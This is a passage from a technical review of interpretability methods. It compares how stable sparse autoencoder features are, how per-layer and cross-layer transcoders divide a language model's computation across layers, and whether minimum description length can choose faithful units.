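Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two runs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

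Two training runs on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature paired with it in another run responded to characters inside longer words.

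Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the right design can produce consistent features. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK autoencoders trained on language model activations. That average doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower percentages, because a pair with a similarity of 0.69 adds 0.69 to an average but counts as a failure under a threshold of 0.7.

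The two groups disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU autoencoders, which penalize the total activation, than between TopK ones. In the experiment with 16 known features, Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true directions much better than a standard autoencoder, which scored 0.63. The results may differ because Song and colleagues set the dictionary size and the number of active features to their true values, which nobody knows for a language model.

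Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that two autoencoders have learned the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK variant, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for matching the reference rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million, even though reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference at 5 million. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features converge with more data, but they have to assume that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it.

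To try to make features more stable, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative activations, then added a penalty on nearly dependent features, and finally used an encoder that computes the code in several steps. In the table below, overlap is the number of features active in both runs on an input divided by the number active in at least one. All results are for Pythia-160M.

| Autoencoder | Squared error | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
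|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The last design worked almost perfectly on artificial data with independent random feature directions, where the similarity was 0.999 and the overlap 0.997. On Pythia it had the lowest error but also the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle for this design is that training does not find the best solution. Paulo and Belrose likewise point to the many local optima of the training loss, and they found that longer training increased agreement.

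The assumption of small reconstruction error therefore clearly fails in practice, and the assumption that training finds the best dictionary probably fails too. Insufficiently varied data may also contribute. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur between runs. This resembles the case where French and "question" always occur together, so the data determine a plane but not the two directions in it.

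### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every run with a given dictionary size agreed, a different size might give different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If every colour and shape is either present or absent, both dictionaries are exact. If the six colour and shape directions are also linearly independent, each dictionary satisfies the spark condition for its own $k$. The larger dictionary has a lower L0, the number of features active on an input, because it needs one feature instead of two. Sparsity therefore favours the nine combinations, although most people would consider the six colours and shapes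 more basic.

Leask and colleagues looked for such effects in GPT-2 small. When they doubled the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Other features in larger dictionaries were finer versions of a single feature in a smaller one (feature splitting). Some resembled several smaller-dictionary features at once, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

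They also trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary to see whether these could be broken down further. It described each direction with about four of its features. The direction for "Einstein", for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These descriptions explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Many features in large dictionaries are therefore at least partly combinations of simpler ones.

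Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of a basic set of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose an exact dictionary has $M$ features, at most $K$ of them active at a time, and satisfies a version of the restricted isometry property. They prove that any other exact dictionary with this property has at least $K$ active features on some inputs, and at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ features in total.

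This theorem does not apply to the colours and shapes because it requires every set of $K$ features to occur together in the data, with strengths that vary freely. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied continuously and independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane, and no finite set of directions could represent every blue square exactly with only one active feature. Whether sparsity favours basic features or combinations therefore depends partly on how much their strengths vary in the data.

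Peng and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary that is too small still approximately recovers the most common basic features. They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. In some cases a broad feature split as the dictionary grew but returned at a still larger size. This is good evidence for a stable core of common features in those models. It is weaker evidence about the layers inside a language model, because the theory requires the number of active features to be set roughly correctly, and nobody knows the right number for those layers.

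The theorem does not cover larger dictionaries with the same number of active features. For example, we could replace the feature "French" with "French recipes" and "other French text", both with the original direction. Exactly one of them is active on each French text, so the reconstruction and L0 stay the same. The spark condition excludes this split because the two directions are parallel, but a trained autoencoder could learn two slightly different directions instead.

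Under a weaker notion of identifiability, such splits count as equivalent to the original feature. This can be reasonable for finding directions, but it leaves the number of features undetermined. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) study recovery when each activation is a random, sparse, nonnegative mixture of features. They analyze a training method that adjusts each feature's threshold to control how often it activates, and prove that it recovers all the features if the data follow their statistical model. The proof therefore applies to a language model only if its activations follow that model. In tests on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, a practical variant learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with.

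### From one layer to several

None of these theorems determines whether features at different layers belong to the same circuit unit. In the French case, the MLP in each of the three layers outputs $\tfrac{a}{3}v$ in both the parallel wiring and the chain. If we train a separate autoencoder on each layer's outputs and every condition for uniqueness holds, each dictionary contains $v$, so we have three features, one per layer.

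We could instead join the three outputs into one long vector before training. The data then contain

$$\tfrac{a}{3}(v,v,v),$$

which one feature with direction $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(v,v,v)$ describes exactly. If the conditions hold for the joined data, this feature is unique too. A sparsity penalty that counts active features across all layers would prefer one joined feature to three separate ones, but the uniqueness theorems apply equally to both. They start from a given matrix $X$, and the researcher has already decided which layers to put in it.

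## How per-layer and cross-layer transcoders divide the same computation

A researcher who trains a transcoder decides in advance which layers a single feature may write to. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) can produce only layer-local units, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also produce cross-layer units. Both can predict a model's MLP outputs well, so when their diagrams disagree, accurate prediction doesn't show which one follows the model's own steps.

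### Equations and training losses

Write $x_\ell$ for the vector that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads at one token, and $y_\ell$ for the vector it writes. Both kinds of transcoder first compute feature activations from $x_\ell$:

$$a_\ell = \sigma\big(W^{\text{enc}}_\ell x_\ell\big).$$

The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is often JumpReLU, which replaces any number below a learned threshold with zero and leaves larger numbers unchanged. A PLT predicts the layer's output from these activations alone:

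$$\hat y_\ell = W^{\text{dec}}_\ell a_\ell.$$

A CLT adds the contributions of features that read at earlier layers:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{\text{dec}}_{k\to\ell}\, a_k.$$

Some versions, such as that of Draye and colleagues, also have bias terms. If every decoder matrix with $k<\ell$ is zero, the CLT is a stack of PLTs. A CLT can therefore have layer-local units, and training determines whether it does.

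Ameisen and colleagues train their CLTs to minimize

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y_\ell - y_\ell\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert w_{\ell,i}\rVert\, a_{\ell,i}\big).$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which $a_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $w_{\ell,i}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end (in a PLT, there is only one), and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones, so each strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, however strong it is.

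The CLT is a special case of the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced to find features shared by several layers. In its basic form, a crosscoder reads from all the layers at once. If $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, then

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\text{enc}}_\ell h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\text{dec}}_\ell f + b'_\ell,$$

and the training loss is

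$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat h_\ell - h_\ell\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert w_{\ell,i}\rVert.$$

Here $w_{\ell,i}$ is feature $i$'s decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and the penalty sums the lengths of these vectors instead of taking the length of their concatenation.

| Method | What a feature reads | What it helps predict | Assumption about layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP | A few features of a layer's own input explain its output |
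| CLT | The input of one MLP | The outputs of that MLP and all later ones | Features read at one layer can explain what later layers write |
| Crosscoder | Activations at every layer | Activations at every layer | Whatever activates on the same inputs is one feature, even if its direction changes |

Because a basic crosscoder reads late layers to reconstruct early ones, it can describe what the layers have in common but not the order in which they compute it. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a causal version, in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs the residual stream at that layer and all later ones. This version needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as the basic crosscoder.

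Large decoder vectors at many layers are only weak evidence that those layers compute a crosscoder feature together. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that the decoder norms of standard crosscoders spread evenly across layers, but that on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. The decoder norms show where a feature is useful for prediction, which can include layers that pass it on without computing it.

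### Shorter paths and higher scores

Ameisen and colleagues chose cross-layer features partly because models have to keep strengthening a feature to preserve it. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, and each layer divides its input by that norm, so a feature written early fades relative to everything else unless later layers add to it. PLTs represent this repeated strengthening with a similar feature in layer after layer, as in the Copenhagen example, while a CLT can represent it with one feature. If a PLT fails to learn one link in a long chain, an analyst also can't trace the path back any further.

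They compared the two methods on their 18-layer model, using ten million features for each. Across their test prompts, the CLT gave shorter paths, and moving from PLTs to a CLT improved the completeness and replacement scores more than any other change of method. The table gives figures for two example prompts, not averages:

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length (Copenhagen prompt) | 2.3 | 3.7 |
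| Completeness score (second prompt) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score (second prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Path length is the average number of steps from the input tokens to the output, weighted by influence. Completeness is the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms, averaged over all nodes in the graph and weighted by their influence. The replacement score is the share of the influence from tokens to output that travels along paths without error terms.

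The CLT can have a much higher replacement score because its paths are shorter, even if its individual steps are no more accurate. Suppose every step in a graph loses a fifth of its influence to error terms. A path of 2.3 steps then keeps about 60% of the influence, and a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 44%. The nearly equal completeness scores on the second prompt suggest that much of the gap in replacement scores there may come from path length.

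Neither score tests whether the features follow the model's own steps, but perturbation tests come closer. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and its substitutes in the same way, the directions of the effects matched about equally well for CLTs and PLTs. The PLTs had the smaller error one layer after the perturbation, but the error of the largest PLTs grew slightly faster over several layers.

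Training compute isn't a clear reason to prefer PLTs either. In a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder weights per feature as a PLT. But with equal training compute, CLTs performed better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed fewer features in total.

The usual intervention on a cross-layer feature can hide a wrong division into units. Suppose an analyst tries to double the French feature by adding $\tfrac{a}{3}v$ to the output of each of the three layers. In the parallel wiring, the final signal doubles to $2a$. In the chain wiring, the second and third neurons also respond to the earlier additions, so the signal reaches $\tfrac{17}{6}a$, or about $2.8a$.

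Ameisen and colleagues prevent this double counting by calculating the altered MLP outputs beforehand and holding the layers at those values. Both wirings then give $2a$, whether or not the later layers read from the earlier ones. They acknowledge that the procedure nearly guarantees agreement on direct effects between features. Such a test is informative about the effects further downstream.

### How the sparsity penalty chooses a division

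Suppose a feature writes to $N$ layers, with a decoder vector of length $r$ for each. Joined end to end, these vectors have length

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \dots + r^2} = \sqrt{N}\,r,$$

while adding their lengths gives $Nr$. A separate feature in each layer, equally active, would also have a total length of $Nr$. A penalty on the joined vector therefore gives a discount to any feature that writes to many layers. One feature that writes to nine layers costs as much as three layer-local ones, as long as the penalty is roughly linear.

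Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that penalizing one multi-layer feature less than several single-layer features pushes computation into early layers. Some features have to be active in the first layer anyway to predict its output. Giving one of them a second decoder vector of the same length raises its norm from $r$ to $1.41r$, whereas a new feature in the second layer would add another $r$. Each further layer adds less, and the tenth adds only $0.16r$. First-layer features benefit most because only they can write to every layer.

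In the French case, a linear penalty comes to $3 \times \tfrac{a}{3} = a$ for three layer-local features and about $0.58a$ for one cross-layer feature. The cross-layer feature is a reasonable description of the parallel wiring, in which all three neurons read $u$. But the penalty falls by the same amount in the chain wiring, where the second and third neurons read $v$, because both terms of the loss depend only on activations, which are identical in the two networks. The loss would therefore favor one feature that reads $u$ whichever network the CLT was trained on.

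Before Anthropic trained CLTs, Lindsey and colleagues there had compared two sparsity penalties for crosscoders. They summed the decoder norms across layers, which makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders and suits a search for layer-specific features. They noted that taking one norm of the joined decoder vectors gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features. That helps produce a compact graph, but it rewards merging features across layers whether or not the layers work together.

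The tanh in the CLT penalty makes the discount depend on how strongly a feature is active. The next table gives the penalty for explaining nine layers, leaving out the factor $\lambda$. For a feature that writes to just one of the layers, the number inside the tanh is 0.1 in the weak case and 2 in the strong case.

| Division | Weak activity | Strong activity |
|---|---|---|
| Nine features, one per layer | 0.90 | 8.68 |
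| One feature, decoder vectors joined | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| One feature, decoder norms summed | 0.72 | 1.00 |

When features are strongly active, joining and summing give the same result because tanh has levelled off. The penalty is then close to a count of features, so one feature gets a far smaller penalty than nine with either method. When features are weakly active, summing removes most, but not all, of the single feature's advantage.

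### A two-step circuit that a CLT turned into one step

Lange and colleagues tested the argument on a network whose weights they set by hand, so they knew its circuit exactly. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$, using two MLP layers joined by a residual stream. Four neurons in the first layer compute

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
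$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for $c$, $d$, $g$ and $h$. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the stream.

They trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained PLTs for comparison. Both methods reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but the CLT never activated a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features. Four of them each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate results.

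A graph drawn from this CLT would lead directly from the inputs to the answer. In the real network, the second neuron reads the intermediate values $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and the network can't compute the answer if this connection is cut. The PLT recovered this step with a second-layer feature that reads only those four values and activates only when the answer is true.

A simplified calculation shows why the CLT has an incentive to skip the step. Features that copy the network's neurons need three active units when both pairs differ, one when a single pair differs, and none otherwise, which averages 1.25 over the 16 inputs. Alternatively, the CLT could use a lookup table with one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs that produce any output. The average is then 0.75. (Lange and colleagues standardized the activations before training, so the CLT they trained has a different table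 and a higher average.)

Summing the decoder norms would reduce the table's advantage but not remove it. For an input where both pairs differ, the three copied neurons have a total linear penalty of 3. The single table feature has a penalty of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ if its decoder vectors are joined and $\sqrt2 + 1 \approx 2.41$ if their norms are summed. Its penalty is still lower in the second case because it also merges two results within the first layer, which a penalty on layers can't prevent.

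The PLT had fewer ways to misrepresent the computation, since some second-layer feature must be active whenever $i$ is 1. But its loss did not require that feature to read the intermediate values. The original inputs are still in the residual stream at the second layer, so four features that each detect one case where $i$ is 1 would also predict $i$ with only one active at a time. The PLT learned the real step, although those four features would have been equally sparse.

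The lookup table and the network agree exactly on the training inputs but can differ on others. For example, on the input $(0.8, -0.8, 0.8, -0.8)$, a true case shrunk by a fifth, the network computes $e = g = 0.6$ and $i = 0.2$. A table feature that responds in proportion to its pattern once the input passes 75% of full strength gives $i = 0.8$. Researchers disagree about whether unfaithfulness matters beyond such wrong predictions.

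The experiment shows that a CLT can skip a real step and still reconstruct everything perfectly, but not how often this happens in language models. The CLT had 64 features for only 16 inputs, which made a lookup table easy to build, and a criterion that also penalised dictionary size would favour it less. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible when there are far more possible inputs.

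### Where CLT features read in real models

If relying on early features lets a CLT activate fewer features in total, it should activate more early features than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer, with an average of about 12 to 15 active per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers throughout. They also trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so joint training doesn't explain the difference.

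The study then traced which layers' features contributed to the most likely next token on a set of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The number of prompts is 60 in the text but 45 in a figure caption. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative contribution grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but a perfectly faithful CLT could produce them too. The method assigns a cross-layer feature to the layer where it reads, so a feature that reads at layer 1 and writes to layer 20 counts as early. If the layers do build that feature together, the early label is correct. The CLT and PLTs in the Gemma comparison also came from different groups, so their training may have differed in other ways. Lange and colleagues call this evidence indirect.

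Later results on a larger model are more mixed. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. For each token, their method keeps the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers, so the count per layer can vary. The count peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, in the middle of the network, rather than in the first layer. It peaked at the same layer in a JumpReLU CLT, which controls sparsity with a penalty.

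Reconstruction difficulty explains much of this pattern. When every layer received ten features, the middle layers had by far the largest errors. From layer 5 to layer 27, a layer's error in that setting correlated at 0.85 with the number of features it received under the flexible budget. But the early layers received more features than expected from their difficulty. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features even though its error was low, while the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the early surplus to the effect Lange and colleagues described, and note that early features partly reconstruct the late layers.

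Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget therefore doesn't remove the incentive, and may strengthen it, because the score that ranks the features is the activation multiplied by the length of the concatenated decoder vectors. All else being equal, a feature that writes to more layers is more likely to be selected. The flexible budget also raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, but that score doesn't penalize a feature for skipping a step.

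Image models are a partial counterexample. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two 12-layer models, in some cases with the same penalty on joined decoder vectors. For image-patch tokens, the features that explained a layer's output were mostly those that read at that layer. For the extra token that summarizes the image, they came from many layers. A CLT can therefore keep mostly layer-local units even when it could merge them, at least where a layer's own input predicts its output much better than the inputs to earlier layers do.

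### Two explanations of a software licence

Lange and colleagues compared the two methods' explanations in detail for one prompt. The MIT licence, a short legal text included in a lot of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". After "and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. The question is whether the model has simply memorized the text or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

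The PLT graph shows two groups of late features that combine to produce the answer. One group promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences feed into the "sell" group. A few direct connections from the licence's words may represent memorization. On this account, Gemma applies its general grammar as usual and adds a small correction for the memorized text.

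The CLT graph also contains a feature that promotes "sell" and one that activates at the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The graph has no counterpart to the present-tense features, so the computation looks like pure memorization.

Lange and colleagues tested whether the present-tense features have any role outside the licence. They generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features activated at the expected place in 11 of the verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. Reversing the features at modest strength changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence they had invented.

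These tests are good evidence that Gemma has a general direction for this verb form and that it affects the answer. The evidence for the rest of the PLT graph is weaker, because intervening on a feature shows what it influences but not what normally activates it. Lange and colleagues say the PLT could be wrong. Gemma may use a shallow lookup here, in which case the PLT graph includes intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't perform, and the CLT graph correctly omits them.

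### Attempts to remove the incentive

Lange and colleagues propose several changes to CLT training, none of which they had tested systematically. They consider the most promising in the near term to be summing the decoder norms instead of taking the norm of the concatenated decoders. A reader who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers, but widened the range of decoder norms, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The effect may be small because tanh levels off, so strongly active features receive almost the same penalty either way.

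Penalizing uneven numbers of active features across layers would reduce that symptom directly, but it could also force a CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does little. Another proposal adds a loss term that rewards features whose activations follow those of real neurons in each layer.

The most drastic change is to limit how far a feature may write, for example to five layers. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip a step within its window, but it could not write directly from the first layer to the last. However, a feature that the model actually builds over 20 layers would appear as at least four units.

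Lindsey and colleagues had already tried limiting crosscoders to a window of layers, hoping to save computation. As they widened the window from one layer to the whole model, the loss improved steadily, and no intermediate width captured most of the gain. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. Reconstruction and sparsity therefore give no natural width for the window. CLTs use narrower windows to make circuits more faithful, but the experiment did not measure whether they do. In the newer design of Zhuo and colleagues, features can still write to every later layer.

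### Invented features in a single layer

Restricting every feature to one layer would not guarantee faithful units either. In the absolute-value example of Olah, a single-layer transcoder invented a feature for a repeated input. The original network computes each coordinate separately:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j) = |x_j|.$$

In the training data, most coordinates can be zero, and the others take random values between $-1$ and $1$. Without repetition, a transcoder with a tanh penalty recovers the network's neurons almost exactly. When Olah repeated the input $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, the invented feature had the form

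$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight inside the feature, not the penalty constant. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, for example, this feature alone outputs exactly $p$ when the input is $p$, a task that otherwise takes three features. The features for the first three coordinates also rotated so that they no longer activated on $p$. Whether such a memorization feature appeared depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty, so more repetition can make up for a weaker penalty.

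The false feature gives the right output at $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes. In the real network, raising the first coordinate by 0.1 raises only the first output. The memorization feature raises all three by 0.1. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, records these responses. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

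Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Whole Jacobians take a lot of compute to calculate, so he estimated the penalty by comparing $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ with $J_{\text{transcoder}}v$ for random directions $v$. The memorization feature disappeared, but the features for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

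Jacobian matching uses more evidence than the ordinary loss because it compares responses to changes that may never occur in the data. The arbitrary scaling of neurons doesn't affect it.

Olah tested the Jacobian comparison only on a single layer, but the French case suggests how it could work for CLTs. In the parallel wiring, the second layer's output depends only on the part of the first layer's input stream that lies along $u$. In the chain wiring, it also depends on $v$, because anything already present along $v$ passes straight to the second neuron. A cross-layer feature that reads only $u$ therefore matches the Jacobian of the parallel wiring but not that of the chain. Comparing Jacobians across layers could distinguish the two networks even though the ordinary loss is the same for both.

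Matching a layer's Jacobian exactly may be the wrong goal in real models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian contains one large effect for that feature and nine small ones that come from the sharing. Olah argues that a transcoder should leave out the small effects. A transcoder can also improve the match artificially by adding barely active features with large weights, which change its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity.

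Measurements suggest that the problem occurs in trained models as well as toy examples. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared transcoder Jacobians with those of the MLPs in the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used. The match appeared to worsen as the transcoders grew, although larger transcoders usually reconstruct better. An alternative that replaces features with sparsely active linear maps matched the MLP Jacobians substantially better at the same sparsity.

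*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the faithful part of a transcoder consists largely of copied neurons. Across 13 open-source transcoders, the paper identified features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single MLP neuron. These features made up around half of all feature activations in late layers. They matched the MLP's Jacobian better than other features did and were more likely to reappear when training started from a different random seed.

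In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. In a dictionary of a million, 22,000 had a close match and 10,500 of those were copies of neurons, so more than half of the stable features did not correspond to a single neuron. Their recurrence across runs is a reason not to dismiss them as noise, though it does not make them faithful.

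A PLT graph is therefore an unreliable standard for judging a CLT graph. Some PLT units correspond to neurons in the model, but others may be artifacts of the sparsity penalty. For the licence prompt, it would be useful to check whether the present-tense features match individual neurons in Gemma. If they do, the model has a layer-local unit that the CLT left out.

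## Choosing units by shortest description

L0 ignores how many units the dictionary holds, so it can favour an enormous lookup table over a short calculation. The minimum description length (MDL) principle also accounts for the dictionary's size. Under MDL, the best explanation of data is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to transmit the explanation.

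A two-part code has a total length of

$$L(U) + \sum_x L(x \mid U).$$

The first part, $L(U)$, describes the set of units $U$ once, for example by listing the numbers in their reading and writing vectors. The second part describes each input $x$ by specifying which units are active and how strongly, with a correction if the result is not accurate enough.

Picking one item from a list of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so ten yes/no answers can pick one of 1,024. If each strength takes $B$ bits, the second part for one input comes to roughly

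$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

L0 is therefore one factor in the second part. Minimizing L0 alone ignores the first part and the extra bits needed to name a unit in a longer list.

### A shared feature and a lookup table

Suppose three layers have dictionaries of 1,024 units each, and all three write the French feature. Naming one unit in every layer takes $3 \times 10 = 30$ bits per input. If we pool the three dictionaries into one list of 3,072 cross-layer units, naming one unit takes about 11.6 bits. The cross-layer description also needs one strength instead of three. Its first part is shorter too, because the cross-layer unit has one reading vector and the three layer-local units have three.

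L0 and description length agree here, but they can disagree about a computation with several steps. For example, a network might receive $n$ pairs of yes/no inputs and compute whether the inputs differ in every pair. This is the AND of $n$ XORs, and the network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* is the case $n=2$. Each pair can differ in two ways, so the answer is "true" for $2^n$ combinations of inputs. A lookup table has one unit for each of these combinations. A stepwise network again has two units per XOR and one for the AND. When the answer is "true", one unit per XOR and the AND unit are active.

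| Number of XORs | Units in the table | Units in the steps | Active in the table | Active in the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| $n$ | $2^n$ | $2n+1$ | 1 | $n+1$ |

L0 always favours the table. Counting units favours the steps from $n=3$, and by $n=10$ the table is almost 50 times as large.

A two-part code adds the bits needed to state the units to the bits needed to name the units used on each input. For $n=10$, suppose each unit takes 100 bits to state. Stating the table then takes 102,400 bits, and stating the steps takes 2,100. On each true input, naming one of the 1,024 table entries takes 10 bits, while naming 11 of the 21 stepwise units one by one takes $11\log_2 21 \approx 48.3$. After about 2,600 true inputs, the table gives the shorter total.

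A better code removes the table's advantage. On a true input, exactly one of the two units for each XOR is active, so one bit per XOR is enough, and the AND unit needs no bits because the other units determine it. Both descriptions then take 10 bits per true input, so the description using the steps stays 100,300 bits shorter however much data there is.

### Sparse autoencoders as compression

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the feature activations for every token. They give $L_0(B+\log_2 D)$ as an approximate upper bound on the bits per token, and compare three ways of describing activations in GPT-2:

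- An existing autoencoder with 25,000 features, 65 of them active at a time, needs 1,405 bits if each strength takes 7 bits.
- Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits.
- A dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text takes 13,993 bits, according to the paper.

The last figure seems to be a mistake. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so naming one of $50{,}257^{128}$ texts takes about 1,999 bits, and adding 7 for the strength gives 2,006. Multiplying by 7 instead gives the paper's figure. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. It also reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact. The first part of the code is the real reason to reject the third dictionary, since nobody could transmit that many entries.

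For ordinary dictionaries, the first part of the description soon becomes negligible as the number of tokens grows. At 8 bits per number, the decoder of the GPT-2 autoencoder takes about 154 million bits. That is as much as the second part takes for 109,000 tokens, but over a billion tokens it adds only 0.15 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore concentrate on the second part, where a larger dictionary still increases the number of bits needed to name each active feature.

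They tested the approach on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths and sparsity to about the same reconstruction error, rounded the activations as coarsely as that error allowed, and calculated each description's length from how often each rounded value occurred. Narrow autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments of digits. Very wide, sparse ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that could be reused in several digits. The result is encouraging, but it rests on looking at samples of features from one simple dataset. They also used description length only to choose among finished autoencoders, not to train them.

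A small calculation in the same paper shows how description length can prevent needless feature splitting. Two features, A and B, are each present in half of the inputs. One dictionary has a unit for each. The other has three units, for "both", "only A" and "only B", so that at most one is active. The split dictionary always has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. Encoding every unit separately, at the best rate for its frequency, gives these lengths for two cases:

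| | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | 2.00 bits | 2.43 bits |
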